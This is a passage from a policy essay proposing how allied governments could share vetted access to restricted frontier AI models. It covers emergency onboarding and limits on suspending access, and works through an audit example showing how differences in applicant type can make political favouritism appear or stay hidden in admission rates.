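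The allies would need to agree on what an approval means. RUSI objects that "trusted partner" is a political label that does not describe any particular level of access, and argues that access frameworks should work across borders from the start. An approval that other countries could rely on would state what the holder may do with the model, which safeguards apply and when the permission ends.

A government might approve its own national champion too easily. To catch this, a team from a second country could recheck a random 20 of each government's 60 files. If officials had misjudged six of the 60, the sample would include at least one of those six about 92% of the time. The rechecks would add 8,000 hours, but the whole process would still take less than a seventh of the time that separate vetting would.

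When applicants are ranked, each government should supply the facts about its own applicants, because it knows them best, but officials from other member countries should decide which band they belong in. Two governments could still trade favours, so an auditor should look for pairs of countries that keep ranking each other's firms unusually high.

### Emergencies and sudden withdrawal

The scheme would need an emergency route, because a hospital under attack cannot wait for the next draw. The article in War on the Rocks recommends emergency onboarding in a major incident, and Hugging Face struggled to find a usable American model after its breach in July. An incident responder that had already passed the screen could get access within hours, for 14 days at most. Officials would record who had asked for the access and send the auditor the reasons for their decision within a week. A minister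 could suggest a company, but the company would have to use the same form as any other, because otherwise the emergency route would soon resemble Britain's high-priority lane.

An allied scheme also needs rules for withdrawing access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recommends that labs preserve access for cybersecurity agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders in allied countries, even when general access ends. Under an allied scheme, the developer would already know who the users were, so it could keep them connected while shutting out everyone else, which Anthropic could not do in June.

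The member governments could agree to four rules:

- A government that wants to end another member's access gives 30 days' notice and written reasons.
- In an emergency it can act at once, but only against the capability or the group of users that creates the danger.
- An emergency suspension lapses after seven days unless the government shows its technical evidence to security-cleared experts from other members and renews the order in writing.
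- Hospitals, utilities and cybersecurity agencies in the scheme stay connected unless the danger comes from their own access.

Under these rules, the Commerce Department could still have suspended Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June while leaving Mythos 5 with operators that had passed the screen. By 19 June it would have had to show allied experts the evidence or let the order lapse, whereas the actual controls lasted 18 days.

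Washington could break such an agreement. American export rules already contain licence exceptions for close allies, and a new exception could cover the scheme's users, but officials can suspend these exceptions without notice. Congress could make suspension harder by requiring officials to publish their reasons. Developers could promise to challenge an unjustified order in court. RUSI notes that Microsoft has made a similar promise to Europe, covering any government order to suspend its cloud operations there. Belfield's local copies would give stronger protection but increase the risk of theft, and an open-weight model could serve as a backup.

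The American government may not want to give any guarantee. Chicago Policy Review expects it to vary the capabilities, terms and assurances of service it offers from partner to partner, and Axios concluded in July that allies would have to get used to being trusted only in some cases. A promise limited to hospitals, utilities and cybersecurity agencies would cover the users with the best claim and commit Washington to much less than a guarantee for every French business.

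### A worked audit

Suppose the 90 days are over and an auditor examines the 600 applications. Before looking at the results, she defines a political tie, perhaps as a donation to a governing party in a member country or a former minister on the board. Sixty applicants have such a tie, and 30 of them (50%) were accepted, compared with 90 of the other 540 (16.7%). A newspaper could truthfully report that connected firms were three times as likely to succeed.

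She then separates the applicants by type.

| Type of applicant | Admitted, with ties | Admitted, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operators | 28 of 40 (70%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Everyone else | 2 of 20 (10%) | 48 of 480 (10%) |
| All applicants | 30 of 60 (50%) | 90 of 540 (16.7%) |

Within each type of applicant, ties made no difference. The overall gap arises because the scheme gave most of its places to infrastructure operators, who made up two-thirds of the connected applicants but only one in nine of the others. Power companies tend to be large and to deal with governments, so this mix would not be surprising.

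A much worse pattern of decisions could produce the same headline figures. In the next table, officials again admit 70 operators and 50 others, and the overall success rates are identical.

| Type of applicant | Admitted, with ties | Admitted, without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operators | 8 of 10 (80%) | 62 of 90 (69%) |
| Everyone else | 22 of 50 (44%) | 28 of 450 (6%) |
| All applicants | 30 of 60 (50%) | 90 of 540 (16.7%) |

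To see how suspicious this is, the auditor can calculate how many connected applicants would have got in at the average rate for their type. That would be seven of the ten operators (70%) and five of the 50 others (10%), or 12 in total, but officials admitted 30. Almost all of the excess is among the applicants outside infrastructure. Officials admitted 22 of them instead of the expected five, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. She would read those 22 files first and compare them with the files of similar applicants whom officials refused.

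Real results will often fall in between. If officials in the first table had still admitted 50 applicants outside infrastructure, but five of them had come from the 20 with connections, the connected applicants' admission rate would have been 25%, against an average of 10%. About one honest scheme in 25 would admit five or more connected applicants by chance, so this result would justify reading the five files but would not support an accusation.

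The lottery is simpler for her to check. She can apply the announced formula to the published numbers and see whether the same applicants win. If they do, nobody tampered with the draw, and she can concentrate on how officials assigned the bands.

The auditor should not work for the agencies that chose the recipients. An allied scheme has the advantage that it can use a joint team from several national audit offices. An American president can dismiss an American inspector general, but not a British or Japanese auditor. The team would need security clearances and the right to see both refused and successful applications.

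Sorting by type can also hide favouritism if officials decide what type each applicant is. Suppose they labelled a friendly cryptocurrency exchange an infrastructure operator, raising its chance of a place from about 10% to 70%. In the first table, the exchange would look like one more operator admitted at the normal rate. The auditor can test for this by giving a second team the applications without names, results or the original labels, and asking it to sort them again. Where the two teams disagree, she should find out who chose the original label and whether anyone asked for it.
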